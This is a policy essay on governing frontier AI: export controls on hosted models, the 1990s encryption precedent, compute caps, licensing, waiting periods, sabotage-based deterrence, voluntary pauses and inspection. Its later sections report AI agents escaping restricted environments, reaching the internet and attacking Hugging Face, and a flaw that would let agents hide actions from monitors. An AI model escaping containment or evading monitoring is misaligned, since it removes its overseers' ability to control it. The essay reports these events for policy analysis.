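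Woodward and Rogoyski note that customers in allied countries had no contractual remedy when they lost access. Governments could negotiate a guarantee of advance notice, or an exemption for hospitals and national cyber agencies. Such a guarantee would be worth less if the American government could set it aside by declaring an emergency. Froman, president of the Council on Foreign Relations, compares American control of AI models with Iran's control of the Strait of Hormuz. Foreign customers who don't want to risk losing American models overnight can build on weaker ones that nobody can take away.

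Rivals advertised this difference at once. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, report that Z.ai released its open-weight GLM-5.2 the next day and promoted it as free of borders. The city government of Rio de Janeiro published a model based on Alibaba's Qwen, and the Japanese company Sakana advertised a model "without the risk of export controls". Graylin and Rosenwasser consider these releases responses to the order, but large models take a long time to train, so the order can explain the advertising better than it explains the models themselves.

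They also report that Chinese open-weight models rose from less than 2% of use on the marketplace OpenRouter in late 2024 to a majority in 2026. An order that came in mid-June cannot have caused most of that rise. Cancelled contracts, or a switch away from American models by governments that had preferred them, would be clearer evidence of lost trust.

Graylin and Rosenwasser also argue that barring foreigners keeps American AI companies from using their own models, since up to 70% of the technical staff at leading companies were born abroad. This overstates the effect, because many of those people are now citizens or permanent residents, whom the order did not cover. But the order did exclude some of the people who build and repair the models. Without a licence, Anthropic's foreign staff could not use Mythos 5 until 26 June or Fable 5 until 30 June.

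William Reinsch, who once ran export controls at the Commerce Department, writes in CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* that strict controls drive buyers to foreign alternatives, while loose ones let adversaries get the technology. He has seen this happen with satellites, night-vision equipment and encryption, and he doubts that any policy avoids both problems.

### The encryption controls of the 1990s

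In the early 1990s the United States classed strong encryption software as a munition, so companies needed a licence from the State Department to export it. The department usually approved only weak versions, often with 40-bit keys. A key is the secret number that unlocks a message. A 40-bit key has 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, possible values, and a computer that tried a million a second would test them all in 13 days. With a 128-bit key, the same computer would need about 10²⁵ years.

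Netscape, which made the leading web browser, therefore produced a version with strong encryption for Americans and a version with 40-bit encryption for everyone else. In 1995 a French student decrypted a message protected by the 40-bit version in about eight days, using computers at his university and research institutes.

By then the controls were failing. Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, had released a strong encryption program called PGP in 1991, and copies soon spread abroad. Prosecutors investigated him for three years and then dropped the case. His supporters printed the source code as a book, which the controls did not cover, and volunteers in Europe scanned it back into a computer. Foreign companies also sold strong encryption. American companies complained about lost sales, and banks and online shops needed security that customers everywhere could use. In 1999 a federal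 appeals panel held that the controls on source code violated free speech, though the court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case. The government removed most of the restrictions in January 2000.

In 2015, fifteen years after the government gave up its export rule, researchers found that many websites still accepted the weak "export-grade" keys and that an attacker could trick some browsers into using them. The rule was meant to keep strong encryption from foreigners, but the flaw it left endangered Americans too.

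The PGP precedent is a poor guide to models that a company hosts on its own computers. Anthropic disabled Fable 5 within hours, but nobody could have recalled the copies of PGP. A skilled programmer could also write good encryption software alone, whereas only a few companies can train a frontier model. A government can therefore enforce a ban on a hosted model, at least until someone publishes a comparable one.

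PGP is a much closer precedent for open-weight models, which people can copy and hide just as easily. An export control imposed after a model's release would mostly restrict people who obey the law.

### Better-defined powers

A government could use a more carefully defined power than the one Lutnick used to control access to models. Alternative powers differ in what triggers them, what evidence they require, how a company can appeal, and what the government can do to the model.

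| Power | Trigger | Evidence | Appeal | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US order of June 2026 | Commerce Department's finding of an unacceptable risk | None published | Licence application; limited court review | Ban on all unlicensed foreign access |
| US control on weights (never enforced) | Training above 10²⁶ operations | Developer's own records | Within the Commerce Department; limited court review | Refusal of a licence to export the weights |
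| Rasser's proposed agency | Planned frontier release, or a credible acute threat | Independent tests and written findings | Courts | Anything from a patch to a temporary shutdown |
| EU AI Act | Serious concern about systemic risk | European Commission's evaluation | EU courts | Fixes, restriction, withdrawal or recall within the EU |

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, since abandoned, created a category of controlled technology, ECCN 4E091, for the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It exempted published weights and the weights of closed models less capable than the best open-weight model.

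The rule's trigger of 10²⁶ operations is easy to apply, since a developer knows roughly how many operations a training run took. Running at 40% of their maximum speed, 25,000 Nvidia H100 chips would take about four months to reach it. But the number of operations doesn't measure how dangerous a model is. If better methods halve the computing power needed every eight months, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations this year could be matched next year with about 3.5 × 10²⁵, well below the limit. Rozenshtein considers weights the best fit for export law, because they are the technology itself. Because the rule applies to weights, it would not have affected Fable 5's foreign customers, who never receive them. China's draft controls also don't restrict API access.

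Rasser wants Congress to create an agency to review frontier models. Every leading developer would submit each new model 30 days before release, a period that would mostly overlap with the company's own testing. If a credible and urgent threat emerged, the agency would have 72 hours to check it and could then impose temporary measures. It would have to give the company a written decision, based on independent tests, within 30 days. A restriction would lapse if the agency missed its deadlines.

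The measures would depend on the danger. A narrow jailbreak might require a patch and closer monitoring, while a dangerous ability behind weak safeguards could justify restricting access until the company strengthened them. If Anthropic's account of Amazon's jailbreak is accurate, Fable 5 would have stayed online while Anthropic built its new filter.

Such an agency would need published criteria for judging a jailbreak. Anthropic is drafting some with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The criteria would rate a jailbreak by how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort an attacker needs, and how easily other people could find it. Based on Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's technique would score very low on the first. But developers benefit from lenient scoring, so the agency should set the thresholds and repeat the tests itself.

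Critics expect the industry to capture such an agency, or politicians to misuse it. Rasser replies that the existing system is open to both, since in June one company's private report to a cabinet secretary led to a worldwide shutdown. He proposes fixed terms for the agency's leaders, competing outside testers and public funding. Money may be the harder problem. He says CAISI, which he would build on, has about 30 staff and has received about $30 million in total since 2024, while one estimate puts the cost of equipping it properly at $84 million a year. An agency without enough skilled testers would have to delay releases or approve them with little scrutiny.

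A licence would also restrict only developers that obey American law, and a 30-day review would delay defenders as well as everyone else. The agency could reduce the delay by letting vetted defenders use a model from the first day of the review. Because the review comes after training, it would not protect anyone from a model that its developer's own staff misuse or fail to contain.

The European Union already has a statutory power to restrict general-purpose AI models. Its AI Act presumes that such a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The European Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand access to a model to evaluate it, and if the evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern, it can require the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict,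 withdraw or recall the model. It can first discuss the problem with the developer and accept binding commitments instead. The developer can challenge a decision in the EU's courts.

The European Commission's power over a model depends on where the company offers it, so nobody has to check users' nationality. The power applies only within the EU, so although the Commission could take Fable 5 off the European market, it could not keep the model from attackers elsewhere or restore it to European hospitals after the US government had cut them off.

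## Limits on developing more capable models

The European Commission can recall a model, and the agency that Rasser proposes could shut one down, but only after somebody has trained it. By then a thief can steal the weights, a rival can train on the model's answers, and agents running inside the laboratory can misbehave. A limit on development applies before training, and it also spares companies from having to tell honest users from dishonest ones, because nobody gets the capability.

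Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models," because AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He speculated that within 6 to 12 months, agents that behaved as badly but were more skilled could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

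The value of a slowdown depends on what people do with the time. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because that year's models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently, so researchers could learn little from them about how dangerous models behave. Today's models cheat and break out of test environments, and he believes an extra year or two of studying them could greatly reduce the risk. His argument is weaker if the worst problems appear only in models not yet trained.

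Competition makes developers accept more risk than they otherwise would. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton set the highest acceptable chance of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million. They think officials in an AI race might tolerate a more than 10% chance of losing control if the alternative were falling behind. A limit that also bound the rival would remove that reason to take the risk.

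Proposals differ in how far they would restrict AI development. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, called for a prohibition on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and the public strongly supports it. AI Safety Newsletter counted more than 50,000 signatories. Amodei's sequel of 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and proposes a law that would slow it instead.

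### Caps on training compute

A government could cap the number of operations in a training run. The developer can work out the number before it starts:

operations = chips × top speed of each chip × share of that speed achieved × time

An official could therefore judge whether a planned training run would exceed the cap from the size of the data centre and the schedule. The law would have to define what counts as one run. After the first stage of training, developers use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is trained to repeat the behaviour that scored well. If the cap covered only the first stage, a developer could shift more of the training to reinforcement learning.

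The main technical objection is that better algorithms erode the cap. If efficiency improves g-fold a year, the time until a capability needs only a tenth of the original compute is:

t = ln 10 / ln g

Estimates of g vary widely, so the table shows two values for a capability that needs 10²⁶ operations today.

| Operations needed | H100s for a four-month run | Years until then if g is 3 | Years until then if g is 6 |
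|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ | 25,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 10²⁵ | 2,500 | 2.1 | 1.3 |
| 10²⁴ | 250 | 4.2 | 2.6 |

A cap of 10²⁵ operations would therefore block this capability for 1.3 to 2.1 years. To block it for longer, the government would have to keep lowering the cap, and it would soon be inspecting universities and small companies. A 250-chip run would fit within the roughly 750 H100s that the November rule on rented chips lets a restricted company use.

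A fixed cap on compute can slow the leading developers considerably, even as efficiency gains erode it. Suppose that developers increase their compute fourfold each year while efficiency improves threefold, so that effective compute grows 12-fold. Under the cap, the leaders' effective compute would grow only threefold. If each multiplication of effective compute brings a similar gain in ability, their progress would fall to about 44% of its former speed (ln 3 / ln 12). It might fall further, because Gundlach and colleagues found that many efficiency gains depend on very large runs. But developers below the cap could keep increasing their compute until they reached it, so the cap would also narrow the leaders' advantage.

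OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) proposed that the leading developers could agree to limit the growth of frontier capability to a certain rate per year. This avoids the erosion problem, but it requires measuring capability, which is much harder than counting operations.

### Permits, thresholds and waiting periods

Under a licensing system, a regulator would decide whether to allow each large training run. Amodei's proposed law comes close to this. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), developers at or near the frontier would have to assess the risks when they start training a new model and again when they start using it internally. Government agencies or approved outsiders would test and audit the models. The regulator could block a model's training, internal use or release if the model posed an unacceptable risk or its security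 was inadequate for its abilities.

The regulator would sometimes have to judge a model before it has been trained. Developers can forecast some results. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had used much smaller training runs to forecast how well GPT-4 would predict text. Nobody can forecast as reliably whether a model will be able to break into a network or deceive its testers, so a regulator might have to let training begin and test the model at intervals along the way.

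Limits that take effect only when there is evidence of danger avoid some of the guesswork. In *Coordinated Pausing*, Alaga and Schuett propose that developers test their models for dangerous capabilities and pause certain work whenever a model fails. The developer would then notify others, who would pause related work too. All of them would study the capability and prepare safeguards before resuming. Because the pause begins only after a dangerous model exists and has failed a test, the scheme cannot protect against a model that does damage during training or hides its abilities from the testers.

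OpenAI proposed its own thresholds on the day Amodei published his sequel, calling for "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people" in *People must remain in control of the future*. Developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. OpenAI would focus the first threshold on whether people can still monitor what a model is doing, which it says has become harder as models have improved. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), the idea builds on a 22 November essay by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who asked developers to agree on shared measures of progress.

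OpenAI wants to base the thresholds partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

N is the number of tokens in the text, and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the correct token in position i. A better model has a lower perplexity. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8.

Perplexity is a precise measure, but it is easy to misread across companies because it depends on how each model divides text into tokens. Suppose two models find the same passage equally predictable, so that −Σ ln pᵢ is 2,000 for both. If one divides the passage into 1,000 tokens, its perplexity is e², or about 7.4. If the other divides it into 1,250 tokens, its perplexity is about 5.0. A regulator could correct for this by dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens and requiring every company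 to use the same unpublished text, but other problems would remain. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), citing TechCrunch, reports that Pachocki acknowledges perplexity misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI has published its own models' scores over time, but outsiders cannot check them because it calculated them on internal code.

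Amodei also wants what he calls a speed limit. A developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation, which would give human researchers time to examine the model. Anthropic is testing a 14-day version. The table shows how many generations a developer could produce in a year if it had to wait between generations.

| Days needed to build a generation | No wait | 14-day wait | 90-day wait |
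|---|---|---|---|
| 180 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| 90 | 4.1 | 3.5 | 2.0 |
| 30 | 12.2 | 8.3 | 3.0 |
| 5 | 73.0 | 19.2 | 3.8 |

A required wait would have little effect at today's pace but a large one if AI made research very fast, which is when Amodei most wants to slow development. Unlike a compute cap, it would not weaken as algorithms improve. A developer could undermine it by releasing many improvements, each too small to trigger the wait, or by continuing its research with the previous model.

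### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues think such limits won't bind great powers unless they are backed by force. They call a voluntary moratorium "more an aspiration than a viable plan". Their alternative is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), named after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. Each state knows that if it tries to build AI that could dominate the others, they will disable the project.

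The attacks would start with spies reading a developer's messages. Saboteurs could then corrupt training data or make chips fail more often. Because training runs often go wrong anyway, the developer might not notice the sabotage. If that failed, a state could openly attack a data centre's cooling or power supply, first with cyberattacks and eventually with missiles. Burying the data centre would not help much, because construction would take three to five times as long and rivals could sabotage the project in the meantime.

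This kind of limit needs no treaty and no agreed measure of capability. But it asks a great deal of the saboteurs. If success is worth V to a state and an attempt costs C, the state will still try unless the chance of sabotage, q, satisfies:

q > 1 − C/V

If the prize were worth ten times the cost of the project, rivals would have to stop more than nine in ten attempts to deter a state from trying. Fear of a wider war might deter the state even if rivals could stop fewer attempts, but it might also deter the rivals from sabotage. Sabotage would get harder as better algorithms allowed projects to be smaller and more dispersed. It would also come too late once the developer had finished training and stored copies of the weights elsewhere.

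Secrecy is another difficulty, because a threat deters only if the other side knows about it, while covert sabotage works best when nobody suspects it. Corrupted training data might also leave a rival with a model that works but behaves unpredictably. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend making the stages of escalation clear in advance, building data centres far from cities, and using the threat of attack to obtain inspections, so that sites that only run chatbots are not attacked. They do not expect the standoff to last for decades. MAIM is therefore best understood as a dangerous way to enforce an agreement on limits, or to hold rivals back until they reach one.

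### Would rivals simply continue?

In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its unconditional pledge to pause training if its safeguards were inadequate. Fortune (2026) quotes the company's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, as saying that it "wouldn't actually help anyone" to stop alone while competitors pressed ahead. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a growing consensus among developers that they may soon need to slow down, though no company can risk doing so alone.

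In a true prisoner's dilemma, each company would rather race ahead while the other slows down, so both would race even if each knew what the other was doing. But if each prefers a joint slowdown to winning a dangerous race, it mainly needs assurance that the other has slowed down. OpenAI's complaint that it makes safety decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards" fits this second case, but a company in a prisoner's dilemma would also say this. Commercial pressure creates at least a partial prisoner's dilemma, so a credible scheme would probably need penalties as well as inspectors.

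Kaplan's objection is weaker for short delays by a company with a lead. AISI found that open-weight models trailed by four to seven months in cyber skills, and six weeks is about 20% to 35% of that gap. A follower that learns partly from the leader's outputs would slow down too. The gap between Anthropic and OpenAI is much smaller, however, and if one of them delayed for a year, it would probably just lose its customers to the other.

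Amodei wants to respond to competition from China by widening the American lead. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he supports controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, along with measures against the theft of model weights and unauthorised distillation. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the American lead is already big enough to allow reasonable precautions. He also asks Amodei whether a pause would be desirable if every relevant country joined, since the Chinese threat would then no longer be a reason to refuse one.

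Chip controls may make it safer for American companies to slow down, but they give China less reason to agree to a joint limit. The Chinese newspaper Global Times described Amodei's September proposal as an attempt "to curb China's AI development", according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Washington might have to offer China something in return for agreeing, perhaps access to chips under inspection.

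### What defenders and newcomers would lose

A limit delays tools for defenders as well as attackers. If it applies only to the leading companies, it also shortens defenders' head start, as a long government review would. A six-week pause would cut a five-month head start to about three and a half months.

The effect is different if the limit also binds developers behind the leaders. Defenders can keep using existing models to find flaws, while power plants and hospitals get time to install fixes before the next generation of models exposes more. Defenders would be worse off only where the next model would have helped them more than it helped attackers. The loss outside security could be larger. Amodei expects AI to help cure most major diseases, and his father died of an illness that became curable a few years later. Anyone proposing a long halt has to weigh such deaths against the risk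 it avoids.

Enforcement would also concentrate power. An official who can refuse a training permit can favour one company or punish another, an obvious concern after the June order against Anthropic. Established companies may welcome rules that newcomers cannot afford to follow. Amodei proposed his rules while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, which is a reason to look closely at the details but does not make his argument wrong.

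Applying the rules to only a few developers would reduce this danger. OpenAI's 2023 proposal would have let companies and open-source projects work below a high threshold without licences or audits. Amodei wants clear procedures for blocking a model and wants states to stay free to pass stricter laws. These protections would last longest if the threshold rose with the frontier, because training costs keep falling.

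An agreement among companies would avoid giving officials this power, but competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing on how much to produce. Amodei accepts that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support.

### What companies have stopped so far

Four company pauses or delays in the second half of 2026 show what voluntary limits look like in practice.

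| Company | What it stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning for models it meant to release | Two weeks |
| Anthropic, August | Higher-risk reinforcement learning environments | Several weeks |
| OpenAI, September | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | 11 days |
| Anthropic, from November | The start of the first training stage for its next model | At least six weeks |

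In August OpenAI also held back its largest planned training run, which it says it restarted on 28 August. Smaller runs continued so that staff could test new safeguards, according to Profile.ru's *OpenAI на 2 недели приостановила обучение мощных моделей по соображениям безопасности*. The company estimated that its expanded monitoring uses about 20% as much compute as the monitored models. If OpenAI has a fixed number of chips and monitors everything, that leaves about 83% of them for the models, a small slowdown that continues after the pause.

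The September pause began after a research model got limited access to the internet. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its restricted environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the agents found unknown software flaws and configuration mistakes that let them escape, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI says it found no easy way for the agents to do this without its monitors detecting them. It fixed the weaknesses and resumed training on 1 October.

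The pause did produce repairs, and one of the flaws was in Brotli, a data-compression tool that much of the web uses. Outsiders know less about whether the repairs were enough. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research had separately found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but neither group had verified this. Although eleven days is enough time to fix a network, it is probably far too short to change the goals a model has learned in training.

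Anthropic says its current delay is longer and did not follow an incident. It moved the start of training from November to January. Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work* quotes Amodei as promising to extend the delay if progress on safety and security is unsatisfactory. Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and is moving more than 100 others. It has also postponed the general release of some advanced models. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* reports that the company has found more than 18,000 problems in its internal systems.

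The delay will have a modest effect on capability. Smaller research projects continue, so the delayed run can use whatever they discover. If efficiency triples each year, six weeks of better methods would be equivalent to about 13% more compute. Anthropic also launched Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, during the delay. Still, the company has now voluntarily done, for six weeks, something close to what Kaplan said in February would help nobody. A comparable delay by OpenAI or Google would support Amodei's belief that good practice spreads through competition, but if they use the time to take Anthropic's customers, that would support Kaplan's view.

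### Governments have chosen to talk

AI company staff asked for government help before most of these pauses. In June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warned that AI might soon be able to design its own successors. Quartz (2026) quotes the company as saying that "it would be good for the world to have the option" to slow or temporarily pause development. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American that Amodei wanted to go on at full speed and that he did not think the call was genuine.

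On 28 July employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures when The Next Web published *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and the number later rose to 1,224. According to Fortune (2026), the letter says that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress". It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop these tools. As thezvi points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the letter does not ask anyone to slow down yet, and nobody did because of it.

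President Trump rejected Amodei's September proposal, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". Later that month, six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord covering internal controls and outside auditors. According to Punto Informatico, a law on AI development has better prospects in the new Congress, which will have a Democratic majority, but Trump could veto it.

US President Donald Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping set up a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents at their September summit, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that the talks could cover uncontrollable agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying in November that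 the two countries also expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release.

None of this limits training. Paul Triolo, a China specialist at an advisory firm, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that the channel would first require each government to make its own companies report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on which are serious enough to pass on. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations thinks the summit's results may be close to the most the relationship allows. But a later agreement on limits would require both countries to exchange sensitive facts about their AI companies, and a reporting system would give them practice in doing so.

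### Checking that developers comply

Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* reports that Anthropic offered the control of intermediate-range nuclear missiles as a loose model for a pause in AI development. Under a 1987 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles and let inspectors visit each other's sites. The banned missiles had no legal use, so finding one proved a violation. AI chips have many legal uses, so inspectors would have to find out how the chips were being used.

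Inspectors would need to know how many chips each country has and where they are. Sales records from a few manufacturers and location checks built into the chips would help, but the count would have to be very accurate. If a country had a million H100s and inspectors accounted for 97.5% of them, the missing 25,000 could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in four months. The median estimate of the chips smuggled into China in 2024 was more than five times that number.

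They would also have to monitor the chips they had found. A declared data centre with 100,000 H100s could finish the same run in about a month, so an inspector who visited every six months could miss it. Continuous records of power use and of traffic between chips could show that a large run was under way, because chips exchange data constantly during training. An operator could disguise some of this activity or divide it among several sites, but training would then be slower.

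Inspectors cannot tell from a chip count how efficient a developer's algorithms are, so they cannot tell how capable a model from a permitted run will be. Nor can they use it to enforce a waiting period that bars developers from using a model's ideas or code in the next project. To check that, they would have to read the company's code and records, which states will be reluctant to show a rival. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that an AI system could inspect these on site and report only whether the developer had complied, but they call the idea speculative. Both countries would have to trust the system, and no one has yet shown that an AI system can reliably judge secret code.

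Within one country, people can inspect AI developers. Amodei proposed in September that every frontier developer give outside evaluators the same access as employees, as banks sometimes do with supervisors. Six METR researchers have had such access at Anthropic since mid-October, according to Punto Informatico, and OpenAI has made the same commitment. The blogger thezvi says the companies have not, in practice, shown evaluators everything an employee would see, partly to protect their intellectual property.
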